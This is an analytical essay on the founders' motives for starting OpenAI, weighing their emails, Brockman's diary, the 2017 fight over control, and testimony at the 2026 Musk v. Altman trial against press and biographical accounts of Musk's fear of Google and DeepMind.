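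Musk's warnings also tended to support something he wanted from the recipients. In February 2016 he wanted OpenAI to pay more for researchers, and in early 2018 he wanted his colleagues to accept that Tesla was the best hope. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he had congratulated them in mid-January on a successful fundraising effort and told them they had solved their long-term funding problem. OpenAI published this to discredit him in the lawsuit. If it is accurate, he went from congratulating them to warning of "certain failure" in about two weeks, and the danger from Google probably didn't change that much in that time.

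A letter Musk wrote in November 2018 to someone outside the dispute, Gabe Newell, is more convincing. Musk told Newell, the co-founder of the video game company Valve, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as "an effective counterweight to Google/Deepmind" and was trying to build one through Tesla instead. He hoped Tesla had at least a "dark horse chance to keep Google honest". Newell was on OpenAI's informal advisory board, but Musk wasn't asking him for anything beyond a possible conversation. So Musk probably did still want a counterweight to Google, whatever else he wanted.

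The other founders wrote about DeepMind much less. Brockman disagreed with Musk fairly directly in his answer to the "certain failure" letter. He agreed that OpenAI had to change course, but he wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wanted OpenAI to adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan for people who preferred surrender to nuclear war. OpenAI should let a rival win rather than risk destroying the world in a close race. He probably meant it, because he was trying to keep Musk's support at the time and agreeing about Google would have been easier.

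Altman hadn't dwelt on DeepMind in his published letters of 2015, but he talked about Hassabis more later. In July 2018, Zilis told Musk of an unverified rumour that some of Hassabis's colleagues distrusted him, which she said she had heard from Altman and another friend. In March 2019, Altman texted Musk that he had "some mild Demis updates to share". By then Altman was competing with DeepMind and may well have been worried about it. But he was still talking to Musk and Musk's aide, so these messages have the same weakness as his email of May 2015.

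### The price of computing power

The founders reopened the question of OpenAI's structure because competing with Google now required many more computers. In June 2017, Sutskever explained to Musk why a small lab could no longer keep up on talent alone. Until recently, a large cluster of machines had let researchers run many experiments at once, but not run any single experiment faster. That advantage was small enough that a university could still compete. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips in one experiment, making it a hundred times bigger than a single machine could manage in a similar time. Sutskever thought the minimum cluster a lab needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

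In July he estimated how many graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train neural networks, each lab had. OpenAI had 600, Facebook AI Research had 15,000 to 20,000, and Google Brain had around 100,000. DeepMind allotted 50 to each researcher and had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo. By these figures, Google Brain was the best-equipped rival, yet the founders' letters about dictatorship focus on Hassabis, who didn't run Google Brain. Musk and his colleagues seem to have worried more about who would control AGI than about which group had the most GPUs.

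Sutskever wanted to raise OpenAI's total to 5,000 as soon as possible, for up to $12 million plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the following year. That was more than half of what donors gave in all of 2017. He expected spending to grow exponentially after that but thought AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. He wrote that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might be large enough for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" with the right algorithm, though finding it might take another two to four years.

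Sutskever wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to a chip from the start-up Cerebras, which he thought would put OpenAI far ahead of the competition. A balance of power would have required only equality, so his plan makes more sense if he believed that the first AGI would decide everything, as Altman had implied in 2015, or if he simply wanted to win.

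They also saw China as a rival. On 21 July, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that China would "do whatever it takes" to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit business in research and hardware in 2018, and turn into a government project at an unknown later date.

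On 11 August, OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota. Musk wrote that night, "This is the triggering event," and called for a meeting on the lab's next step.

### Terms for a new company

Musk withheld money while he negotiated. In February 2016 he agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, and by August 2017 his money manager, Birchall, counted $31.4 million in gifts. Birchall then held back the next quarterly $5 million and asked Musk whether to keep doing so, and Musk said yes. According to *Musk’s biggest loyalist became his biggest liability* (Lopatto, 2026), Zilis noted on 20 August that the freeze would probably have "a big psychological impact" on the others if they found out. Musk told Brockman and Sutskever on 1 September, at least twelve days after the freeze began.

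On 28 August, Zilis sent Musk a summary of what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. They would accept near-full control by Musk at first if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company, or less control if he spent less time. They could not accept one person having absolute control of AGI once it existed, so they wanted an "ironclad" agreement that would spread power after two or three years. Musk replied only that he found this "very annoying" and had had enough, and that Zilis should encourage the two men to start their own company.

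Talks continued anyway. On 4 September, Brockman and Zilis exchanged messages about Musk's terms, and one of them described him as "fairly non-negotiable" on holding 50% to 60% of the shares. Brockman and Sutskever drew up a table of shares that gave him just over half, so they were prepared to let him own most of the company. The harder question was who would govern it.

| Proposal, September 2017 | Musk | Altman | Brockman | Sutskever | Others |
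|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, as Brockman and Sutskever proposed | 51.2% | 11.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% | 15.8% |
| Board seats, as Sutskever proposed | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Board seats, as Musk proposed | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Musk's larger board of sixteen | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Under Sutskever's plan for the board, the three others could have tied with Musk, but a fourth seat would let Musk outvote them. He wrote on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because the board would grow to twelve or sixteen people. At sixteen, he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called the least he would be comfortable with. He wrote that if everyone else they had asked to join was truly against them, "we should probably lose".

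His own rule for adding directors made that promise much weaker. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block an appointment. With four seats, Musk could have held the board at seven and kept his majority indefinitely. He may not have noticed, since he wrote late at night and complained of being "super tired", and the rule would have protected the other three as well. But he had known for two weeks that the others wanted a guarantee with a time limit, and his proposal didn't contain one.

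Musk also wanted to be chief executive, as did Altman. OpenAI says Musk argued that he needed and deserved a majority of the shares, partly because he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. It also says he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI when they discussed who would succeed him, and Bloomberg reported similar testimony by Altman. On 15 September, on Musk's instructions, Birchall registered a public benefit corporation named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

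### The letter of 20 September

Five days later, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a letter from himself and Brockman with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had been about to make their final commitment when they realised they were making a mistake. They had kept quiet about several worries because they feared losing Musk and Altman as partners.

They wrote to Musk that they wanted to work with him so much that they would give up shares and personal control and make themselves easy to fire. But the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want such control, yet he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. He had assured them that he would be restrained because they could leave. They disagreed because they thought that once the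 company was close to AGI, the company would matter more than any individual in it.

They then wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create one. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, when they could design one that ruled this out.

They wrote to Altman that they hadn't been able to trust his judgement fully because they didn't understand what he was trying to achieve. They said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals. But they credited him with standing his ground on long-term control when they had been ready to ignore it.

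Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough, and that they should either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". In a second message he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were no longer on offer. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

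This letter contains the best evidence that anyone besides Musk feared DeepMind in particular. Brockman and Sutskever risked losing their largest donor by telling him something he didn't want to hear. But their agreement with him about Hassabis is weaker evidence than the rest of the letter, because they needed it as a premise. Musk was more likely to accept an argument against his own control if it began with something he already believed.

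They also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that they had been "careless in our thinking about the implications of control for the world" because taking their own success seriously had seemed arrogant. The second admission suggests that preventing an AGI dictatorship wasn't their main reason for joining OpenAI in 2015, since people with that motive would presumably have spent some of the next 21 months thinking about who would control the AGI that OpenAI built. The founders had talked about dictatorship and about power in too few hands, but two of the four apparently hadn't thought the idea through until they had to respond to Musk's terms.

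### Brockman's diary

Brockman has kept a private journal since 2010, typing out his thoughts when he has a hard decision to make. Musk's lawyers obtained hundreds of pages of it. According to Cohen's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*, Brockman told the court that he had written it for himself. Because he wasn't trying to impress a donor or recruit, the journal is better evidence of his motives than any letter. But the parties chose which passages to publish, and a person thinking through a decision may write down ideas he soon rejects.

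According to Fortune (2026), the passage that attracted the most attention is from September 2017. "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," Brockman wrote, and he wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. He then asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and the economics.

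The passage's exact date affects how to read it. TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* places it during the talks, when Brockman would have been comparing possible deals. But Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, places it just days after he told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. In that case, he was privately estimating the value of something he had just said he would give up. Either way, Brockman wanted to get away from Musk in the same month that he and Sutskever wrote of their great desire to work with him. He may have been wavering, or the letter may have overstated that desire out of diplomacy.

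Brockman later admitted in a deposition that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but "definitely mattered" to him, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026).

He wrote the longest published entry around a meeting with Musk on 6 November. He and Sutskever had concluded over breakfast that they "truly want the b-corp" (a public benefit corporation). He ranked a b-corp with suitable controls first, a nonprofit with a lot of money second, and quitting to do their own thing third. He didn't want to tell Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they changed it within three months "then it was a lie". He admitted that "the true answer is that we want him out". But he also wrote that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. Sutskever thought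 they had a moral duty not to push Musk out.

Musk's lawyers used the entry to argue that the founders had deceived him. OpenAI replied that Brockman was worrying about a promise he then decided not to make, and about removing Musk from the board, which he and his colleagues never did. Brockman's fears about competitors matter more for the question of motive. In the long excerpts that OpenAI published, the competitor he worries about is the one Musk might start at Tesla, and he doesn't mention Google or DeepMind.

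The diary therefore supports the view that Brockman wanted money and independence by late 2017, but it provides little evidence of why he joined OpenAI in 2015. He gave up a senior position at a successful company for a nonprofit salary that year, when he had easier ways to pursue a billion dollars if that was his main goal.

### Musk's departure

After the September talks failed, both sides looked for another arrangement. OpenAI says that in early October Zilis passed on new conditions from Musk: two more seats for him on the nonprofit's board, and promises from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for a time or to recruit colleagues away. They never accepted these conditions. Lopatto describes a related idea, apparently Musk's, to give board seats to Zilis, Birchall and another aide so that Musk would control the nonprofit.

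Musk then turned to Tesla. In November 2017 he was considering a "world-class AI lab" there and offered Altman a seat on Tesla's board. According to OpenAI, he proposed making the lab part of Tesla, with an immediate budget of a billion dollars and exponential growth afterwards. Zilis sent him a list of ways forward, most of which involved Tesla. One was to "find a way to get Demis". She considered Hassabis amoral but not immoral, and hoped that time with Musk would make him think about humanity more.

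The other founders considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. OpenAI says that Musk first agreed and then changed his mind. In his letter of 31 January, he rejected the plan, saying it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, and warned that his involvement would either increase a lot or drop to near zero. He left the board the next month and said goodbye to the staff on 20 February. OpenAI wrote in its March 2024 post that he left saying there needed to be a relevant competitor to Google and that he would build it himself.

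### Did they want to stop a dictator or to be in charge?

Nearly everyone in the negotiation held out for something unrelated to Google. Musk wanted most of the shares, the deciding votes and the top job. Altman also wanted the top job, for reasons his colleagues couldn't understand. Brockman was thinking about a billion dollars. Lopatto concluded from Zilis's notes that Musk didn't mind turning OpenAI into a business or absorbing it into Tesla, but did mind not being in control. If that was also true in 2015, these men were really driven by ambition, and fear of Google was their most respectable reason for doing what they already wanted to do.

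A person who sincerely fears a dictator may want control in order to prevent one. Musk had invested in DeepMind and still couldn't stop Google from buying it. According to OpenAI, he told the others that he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it before. In August 2017, Zilis wrote to Birchall, another of Musk's aides, that Musk wanted control "to prevent this from going squirrely". She had no need to make Musk look good to Birchall. But her phrase is vague, and might mean only that Musk didn't want the company to do things he disliked.

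People may ask for control as a precaution or for its own sake, so the request alone doesn't show their motive. Someone who wants control only as a precaution has every reason to accept a safeguard that doesn't depend on their own good intentions, such as a firm date for giving it up. Musk was annoyed when asked for such a date. Zilis told Birchall that the others would not proceed "without a guarantee to switch away from him having control", and added that she and Birchall could call this stupid but the founders were holding firm. Musk's offer to reduce his vote to a quarter suggests that he did want control only as a precaution, but he could have blocked the reduction.

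A person who mainly wants Google to have competition should also help a rival lab that somebody else runs, or at least avoid harming it. Musk hired Karpathy away from OpenAI for Tesla in June 2017, before the negotiation began, and wrote that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me". In October he told a Neuralink co-founder to feel free to recruit from OpenAI. As he left in February 2018, he planned to move three or four more people to Tesla, and he told Zilis that OpenAI had little chance of being a serious force if he focused on Tesla's AI work. He could defend this if he believed what he told Newell, that OpenAI was doomed and Tesla had a small chance. He also kept paying OpenAI's rent. Still, he had decided that the only promising counterweight to Google was a company he ran.

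Brockman applied a version of this test in his November diary. Zilis had told him that of course Musk wouldn't risk his personal fortune on OpenAI or give up on Mars. If Musk really believed that AGI would come first and change everything, Brockman wrote, "then why not?" It is a fair question, but Musk had other large ambitions, and his fear could still have been serious even if he wouldn't spend everything he had on it.

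The same test gives a mixed result for the other founders. A billion-dollar budget at Tesla was the best offer they had for stopping Google, and they turned it down. Brockman and Sutskever had a principled reason, since Tesla's duty to maximize returns for its shareholders might conflict with OpenAI's mission. They also preferred to keep their own lab. Refusing Musk's terms was a real sacrifice because he was their biggest source of money, but it kept them in charge. Altman wrote to Musk in August 2018 that he didn't expect to take any shares in the new for-profit partnership. That is some evidence against greed, but it doesn't rule out a wish for power, since he was going to run the company.

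All four put their own position ahead of the strongest possible challenge to Google at least once in these years, but they may not have had the same priorities in 2015. That June, Musk agreed to a plan that would give him one vote in five, and in December he joined a board of three without asking for a majority. He apparently hoped to stay in the background. He may have expected his money to give him enough influence without a formal majority, as Sutskever had feared that November. But he didn't ask for control until 2017, which would be strange if he had founded OpenAI to control AGI himself.

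## What the founders said under oath in 2026

In his 2015 correspondence with Musk, Altman never explained why he wanted someone other than Google to build AI first, and Musk didn't press him in his replies. At the trial in Oakland, opposing lawyers could ask about such gaps and confront witnesses with their old emails. Lying under oath about something important to a case is also a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison.

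The threat of prison deters witnesses from lying about facts more than about motives. Other people can expose a witness who invents a meeting, but nobody can easily prove that Musk's reason for founding OpenAI was different from the one he gives. After more than ten years, he may sincerely remember a reason that became important to him only later. By 2026, OpenAI had also become enormously valuable and the founders had become enemies, which could have changed what they remembered about 2015.

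The founders also had a great deal to lose. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion, although he had invested no money (Newsday, 2026). WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* put Sutskever's stake at about $7 billion. Altman had only an indirect interest, through Y Combinator. Musk had given up his claim to damages for himself shortly before the trial, according to the Associated Press, but his own AI company competed with OpenAI.

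Musk's account of his own suspicions shows the effect of such interests most clearly. He said he had gone through three phases: full confidence in OpenAI, a growing feeling that the others might be stealing a charity, and certainty that they had. Under cross-examination he dated the middle phase to about 2017 to 2022. The Ringer (2026) called this timing convenient, because he had to persuade the jury that he had learned of the alleged wrong no more than three years before he sued.

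Judge Gonzalez Rogers said that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). Most people outside the courtroom have had to rely on reporters, whose quotations differ slightly. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so" according to Bloomberg and "I think so" according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The difference doesn't change the meaning, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact wording of an answer.

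### Musk's quarrel with Page

Musk testified first, on 28 April. According to The Ringer (2026), he described a conversation at Page's home about how wonderful or terrible AI might be. Musk said he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk called this insane, and Page called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species.

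According to Dawn, Musk told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist.'" He then asked what the opposite of Google would be and answered, "An open-source non-profit."

Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman* described Musk as monotone for most of that day's testimony and most animated when he talked about Page. But he had told the story before, including to his biographer Walter Isaacson, so his animation is weak evidence that he remembered it accurately. *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* noted that he had not told it under oath before and that Page had not commented.

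In court, Musk complained that Page wouldn't mind if machines replaced people. His complaints about Google in 2015 were different. He told Vance then that Page had good intentions but might produce something evil by accident, and he wrote to Altman that DeepMind wanted one ring to rule them all. If Page had already said he wouldn't mind machines replacing people when Musk spoke to Vance, it is odd that Musk described him as merely too trusting. Musk may have been protecting a friend, or may not have taken the remark so seriously at the time.

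### Did they quarrel in 2013 or 2015?

The published versions disagree about when and where the two men argued:

- **2013, at a birthday party.** Isaacson's biography places the argument at Musk's birthday party that year, in front of other guests.
- **July 2015, at a birthday party.** Metz, Weise and colleagues, in their 2023 account for The New York Times, place it at a party for Musk's 44th birthday in California's wine country.
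- **2015, at a meeting.** Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, dated the conversation in Musk's testimony to 2015 but gave no month. The Ringer's report of the same testimony set it at Page's home.

Musk and Page may have had the same argument several times. Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto, and he said in his state-court complaint that he had repeatedly raised the dangers of AI with Page. If they did argue more than once, each version could be roughly right about a different evening. But that would make Musk's claim that one insult led to OpenAI harder to believe, because he would have been hearing Page's opinion for years.

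If the decisive quarrel took place in 2013, about two years before Altman proposed the lab, it can't explain why the founders started OpenAI in 2015. It could explain why Musk soon tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, and why he was ready to listen when Altman wrote to him.

A quarrel in July 2015 would have come too late to prompt the proposal for the lab, which Altman had already made and Musk had answered with "Agree on all" to the plan of 24 June. Nor could it have started Musk's worry about Page, which newspapers had reported in May. It could still have made Musk more committed, since his role grew from a planned visit about once a month to "real involvement" by November.

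A quarrel between Musk and Page could have triggered the founding only if it happened in the first months of 2015, and Roytburg's date allows for that. Even then, Altman was the one who wrote to Musk. Musk replied that the idea was "probably worth a conversation", which is rather cool if Page had just provoked him into starting a laboratory.

The quarrel didn't end the friendship either. Musk testified that Page stopped speaking to him after he recruited Sutskever at the end of 2015. None of the founders' published letters from that year mentions the insult. Something like the argument probably took place, and it may have deepened Musk's fear of Google, but it probably didn't prompt OpenAI's founding.

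### What cross-examination brought out

Musk told the jury that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit company and "specifically chose not to". OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, questioned him about the tax deductions for his donations and about emails from before the founding in which Musk had discussed whether a standard company would be better. Musk protested that the questions were "designed to trick me" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*). The judge stepped in and asked whether OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit in December 2015, and Musk said yes.

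The emails make Musk's statement look incomplete rather than false. He came to favour a plain charity, but only days after suggesting an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit. Altman had proposed a nonprofit in May, so Musk was at most accepting someone else's choice. The tax deductions don't explain much, because a deduction is worth less than the gift.

Musk had already said under friendlier questioning that he never objected to a for-profit arm as long as "the tail" didn't "wag the dog". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026), he recalled that profits would be limited and that the for-profit arm would end once somebody worked out how to build AGI. His published emails from 2015 contain neither condition. He may have agreed to them in conversation, but they also helped his case, since he had to explain why he accepted some for-profit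 plans and sued over another. Lopatto (2026), in *Elon Musk appeared more petty than prepared*, thought this distinction was a weak argument.

Savitt also attacked Musk's claim to have acted for the sake of safety. Musk had said that people building AGI should be free from the need to make money, but he acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, Savitt suggested that Musk's worries grew whenever someone else was in charge. But Musk founded xAI in 2023, so its for-profit status is poor evidence of what he wanted in 2015.

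Musk's 2015 meeting with President Obama is more relevant, because it could show that he tried regulation before turning to a rival lab. Molo told jurors that the government "was not stepping up" and that Musk felt he had to do something, according to *Elon Musk Testifies That He Started OpenAI to Prevent a 'Terminator Outcome'*. Musk said he had wanted to warn Obama about AI. Savitt asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said the meeting was about AI safety. A lawyer's question isn't evidence, and Musk's public warnings from 2014 don't depend on the meeting. Still, the evidence that he exhausted the alternatives before backing a lab is largely his own word.

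Some of Musk's worst moments on the stand had little to do with 2015. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* lists his claim that he never loses his temper, made before he raised his voice at Savitt, and his admission that he didn't know what AI companies' "safety cards" were. These are reasons to be careful with his testimony in general, but they don't contradict his account of the founding.

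### Altman's account

Altman testified on 12 May that he almost didn't start OpenAI because he thought Google was so far ahead that the attempt would be hopeless. This wording is CNN's paraphrase, from Wang's live updates. If he remembered correctly, Google's lead gave him reason to want a rival lab but also to expect it to fail.

Altman's letters to Musk don't express this doubt. In May 2015 he wrote that he could probably get many of the best fifty people, but someone asking for support would naturally keep quiet about his doubts. Brockman's recollection of the summer dinner fits the testimony better, since the guests concluded only that attracting the best researchers was "not obviously impossible". The testimony also helped OpenAI in court, because if Google had seemed almost impossible to catch in 2015, the company had a good excuse for later raising billions of dollars from investors.

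Altman also said that part of the reason for starting OpenAI was that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". He immediately applied this to Musk, recalling a "particularly hair-raising moment" in 2017 when Musk talked about passing control to his children.

The principle is in the 2015 documents, including Altman's draft of the announcement. But in May Altman wanted to keep Google from becoming the owner. In October he proposed that he and Musk be the first two members of a safety board, so he evidently didn't see Musk as the danger then. Sutskever did worry that November about how much influence Musk would have because of his money. Altman's testimony makes it sound as if the founders set up OpenAI to guard against someone like Musk. This was useful to Altman as a defendant, because Musk, his opponent in the case, had once demanded control.

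Molo's cross-examination focused on Altman's honesty. He named four former colleagues, including Sutskever, who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived people. Altman said he believed he was an honest businessman, but *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) quoted him as admitting that there were probably times in his life when he hadn't told the truth. Most of the accusations concerned his management of OpenAI up to 2023. They are a reason to check his claims about 2015 against other evidence, but not to assume those claims are false.

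Molo obtained two answers that bear on the founding. Altman admitted that when he and Musk discussed creating OpenAI, Musk was one of the country's most respected innovators, while Altman had had only modest success in building a company. So Altman had a strong practical reason to want Musk, whatever he thought of Google. Molo also asked what Brockman and Sutskever had meant by Altman's "political goals" in their letter of September 2017. Altman replied that he had been thinking of running for governor of California. This suggests ambition, but wanting public office is hard to connect with starting a nonprofit AI lab two years earlier.

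### Brockman and Sutskever

Brockman's testimony is better evidence of Musk's motives than of his own. He testified that Musk talked about Hassabis "many, many times" in OpenAI's early years and was "very consistent and fixated". The first thing he remembered Musk asking at their dinner with Altman about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?"

Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head* includes these remarks and a 2016 email that supports them. In the email, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that a dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding had been "extremely alarming", and compared DeepMind to a team in the Super Bowl and OpenAI to one in the Puppy Bowl, a television show in which puppies play with toys. Musk wrote the email after the founding but long before the litigation began.

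When Molo asked about the diary entry on reaching $1 billion, Brockman said he had meant that such a sum would make all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Local News Matters reported that he became more energetic when his own lawyer asked about the founding. Brockman said Sutskever kept promising to leave Google and then wavering, and finally agreed by text message just before the launch.

Musk told the jury that he recruited Sutskever. The launch-day emails don't show who persuaded Sutskever. Both men probably helped, and each had a reason to claim the credit. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), Brockman remembered Altman being around much more often than Musk in the early days.

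Sutskever spoke of OpenAI's mission and of his early admiration for Musk as an entrepreneur, which may have been another reason to join. Either could have motivated him without any fear of his old employer. He also testified that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. This helped the defence and protected his $7 billion stake, but he was hardly a reliable ally of the defendants, since he had helped to remove Altman in 2023.

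Lawyers had also questioned Sutskever under oath before the trial, in a deposition on 1 October 2025. The long extracts in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* are mostly about Altman's removal. Asked who would eventually be in charge of AGI, he said it would most likely be someone very good at handling power, and that choosing that person would be like choosing between politicians. He thought it would be very hard for a saint to get the job. He gave this as his view "right now", so it isn't evidence that he expected the same in 2015, when he joined a lab whose founders said it could put everyone's good above its own interest.

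He also admitted that some of his accusations against Altman came from one colleague and that he hadn't checked them, and said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The same caution applies to testimony about the founding, since Brockman could report what Musk asked at dinner but could only infer why Musk was afraid.

### The testimony beside the letters

| Claim under oath | What the 2015 letters contain | How the emphasis helped the witness's side |
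|---|---|---|
| Musk: Google had all the money, computers and talent | Musk worried about looking weak beside Google and Facebook | It made his donation look essential |
| Musk: he came up with the idea | Altman proposed the lab to Musk in May | It made OpenAI's later conduct look like a betrayal of its creator |
| Musk: OpenAI was the opposite of Google | Musk contrasted free access to AI with DeepMind's approach, but doubted the nonprofit form | It made the nonprofit form part of the original purpose |
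| Altman: Google seemed too far ahead | Altman expressed confidence about recruiting | It helped to justify raising money from investors |
| Altman: no one person should control AGI | Altman opposed control by "the few" but proposed a board of five | It made Musk's demands in 2017 look like a breach of principle |
| Brockman: Musk was fixated on Hassabis | Musk attacked DeepMind's approach in the "Freemind" email | It made Musk look more interested in winning than in charity |
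| Sutskever: the mission is larger than the structure | Musk and Altman presented the goal and the structure together | It made the change of structure look less important |

Musk's "opposite of Google" claim is partly accurate. In the "Freemind" email, he described free access to AI as the opposite of what DeepMind wanted. But Altman contrasted OpenAI's nonprofit form with a company "like a Google" in the launch interview. In court, Musk combined the two contrasts and presented them as his own idea, which made the nonprofit seem more central to his thinking than it was on 20 November 2015.

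Musk also claimed to have provided all the initial funding, which the financial accounts can check better than the letters can. Altman testified that he gave $3.75 million when OpenAI first started. Contributions in 2016 from everyone except the Musk Foundation came to about $3.8 million, so if Altman gave his money that year, it made up nearly all of that amount.

### Where the two sides agreed

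Savitt told the jury that Musk ultimately cared about winning the AI race with Google, not about keeping OpenAI a nonprofit. Musk said Google had faced "no counterbalance" in 2015. Both sides' lawyers therefore accepted that Musk had wanted OpenAI to compete with Google, but disagreed about what else he wanted.

The two sides' agreement that Google was a threat is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is. Opponents normally gain nothing by conceding a point to each other, but this one helped both sides' cases.

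Admissions that helped the other side are more useful. Brockman's description of Musk as "very consistent" about Hassabis undermines Savitt's suggestion that Musk worried about AI only when someone else controlled it. Altman called Musk a "critical contributor", although Altman's lawyers were trying to show how little Musk had given. According to *Elon Musk Testifies That He Started OpenAI to Prevent a 'Terminator Outcome'*, Molo said in his opening that Google's progress had worried both Musk and Altman. Musk's complaint of August 2024 had instead portrayed Altman's concern as bait for a con, though Musk had less need of that accusation once he had dropped his fraud claims.

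This makes Musk's fear of Google about as well established as a private motive can be. Altman's is still less certain. Musk's lawyers had stopped arguing that Altman had faked it, and press reports of his cross-examination mention questions from Molo about Altman's honesty, investments and removal in 2023, but none about whether he had really feared Google in 2015.

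## Reporters' and biographers' accounts, and DeepMind's side

Google was not a party to Musk's lawsuit, so no one in the Oakland courtroom was responsible for presenting DeepMind's view of OpenAI's founding. The court record also contains little about what people told each other in person. Between 2012 and 2015, Musk, Hassabis and OpenAI's future founders had several important conversations over lunch, at a party, in a boardroom and at dinner. Most of what the public knows about these conversations comes from journalists and biographers who interviewed the people involved.

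The books and articles draw on fewer independent witnesses than their number suggests. Metz and colleagues spoke to more than 80 people for their 2023 history in The New York Times, but only two of them had attended the birthday party that opens the article, and it cites three who knew about the board meeting it describes. In 2016 Metz had also written about the founding, so his two accounts don't independently confirm each other. The biographies of Musk and Hassabis draw largely on the two rivals themselves. Walter Isaacson got much of his version from Musk, and Sebastian Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*.

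### Musk's attempt to stop the sale

Hassabis seems to have persuaded Musk that AI could ruin his plans. They met in about 2012 at a conference organised by Peter Thiel's investment fund and later had lunch in the SpaceX cafeteria, where Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape the dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk hadn't thought of that. According to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026), he was silent for a full minute, and then invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on the technology.

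Thiel had already put £1.4 million into DeepMind as its first major investor, so two of the people who promised money to OpenAI had backed DeepMind first.

By the end of 2012, both Google and Facebook wanted to buy DeepMind. Metz and colleagues reported that Hassabis and his co-founders required any buyer not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and to have an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders more money than Google did but refused these conditions, so they chose Google.

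Musk heard about Google's plan to buy DeepMind at the end of 2013. According to an extract from Isaacson's biography published by Time, Musk and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise enough money to stop the deal. During a party in Los Angeles, they went into an upstairs closet and talked to Hassabis over Skype for an hour. Musk told him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." Google announced the purchase in January 2014.

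Even if Musk had stopped Google from buying DeepMind, the lab might not have stayed independent. Hassabis had decided to sell because he couldn't compete with the big companies for researchers, and the other known bidder was Facebook, which had rejected the safeguards. Musk and Nosek would have needed enough money to outbid Google and then support the lab for years.

Musk's objection on that call was to Page. He was trying to keep Hassabis free of Google, and he probably wouldn't have done so if he had thought Hassabis was the danger. Two years later, he compared DeepMind's approach to Tolkien's ring. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* asked whether the founders distrusted Hassabis or simply didn't want Google to have AGI. Musk apparently worried about Google first. He may have come to distrust Hassabis after the sale, or he may have used DeepMind's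 name to mean Google.

### The safety board's only meeting

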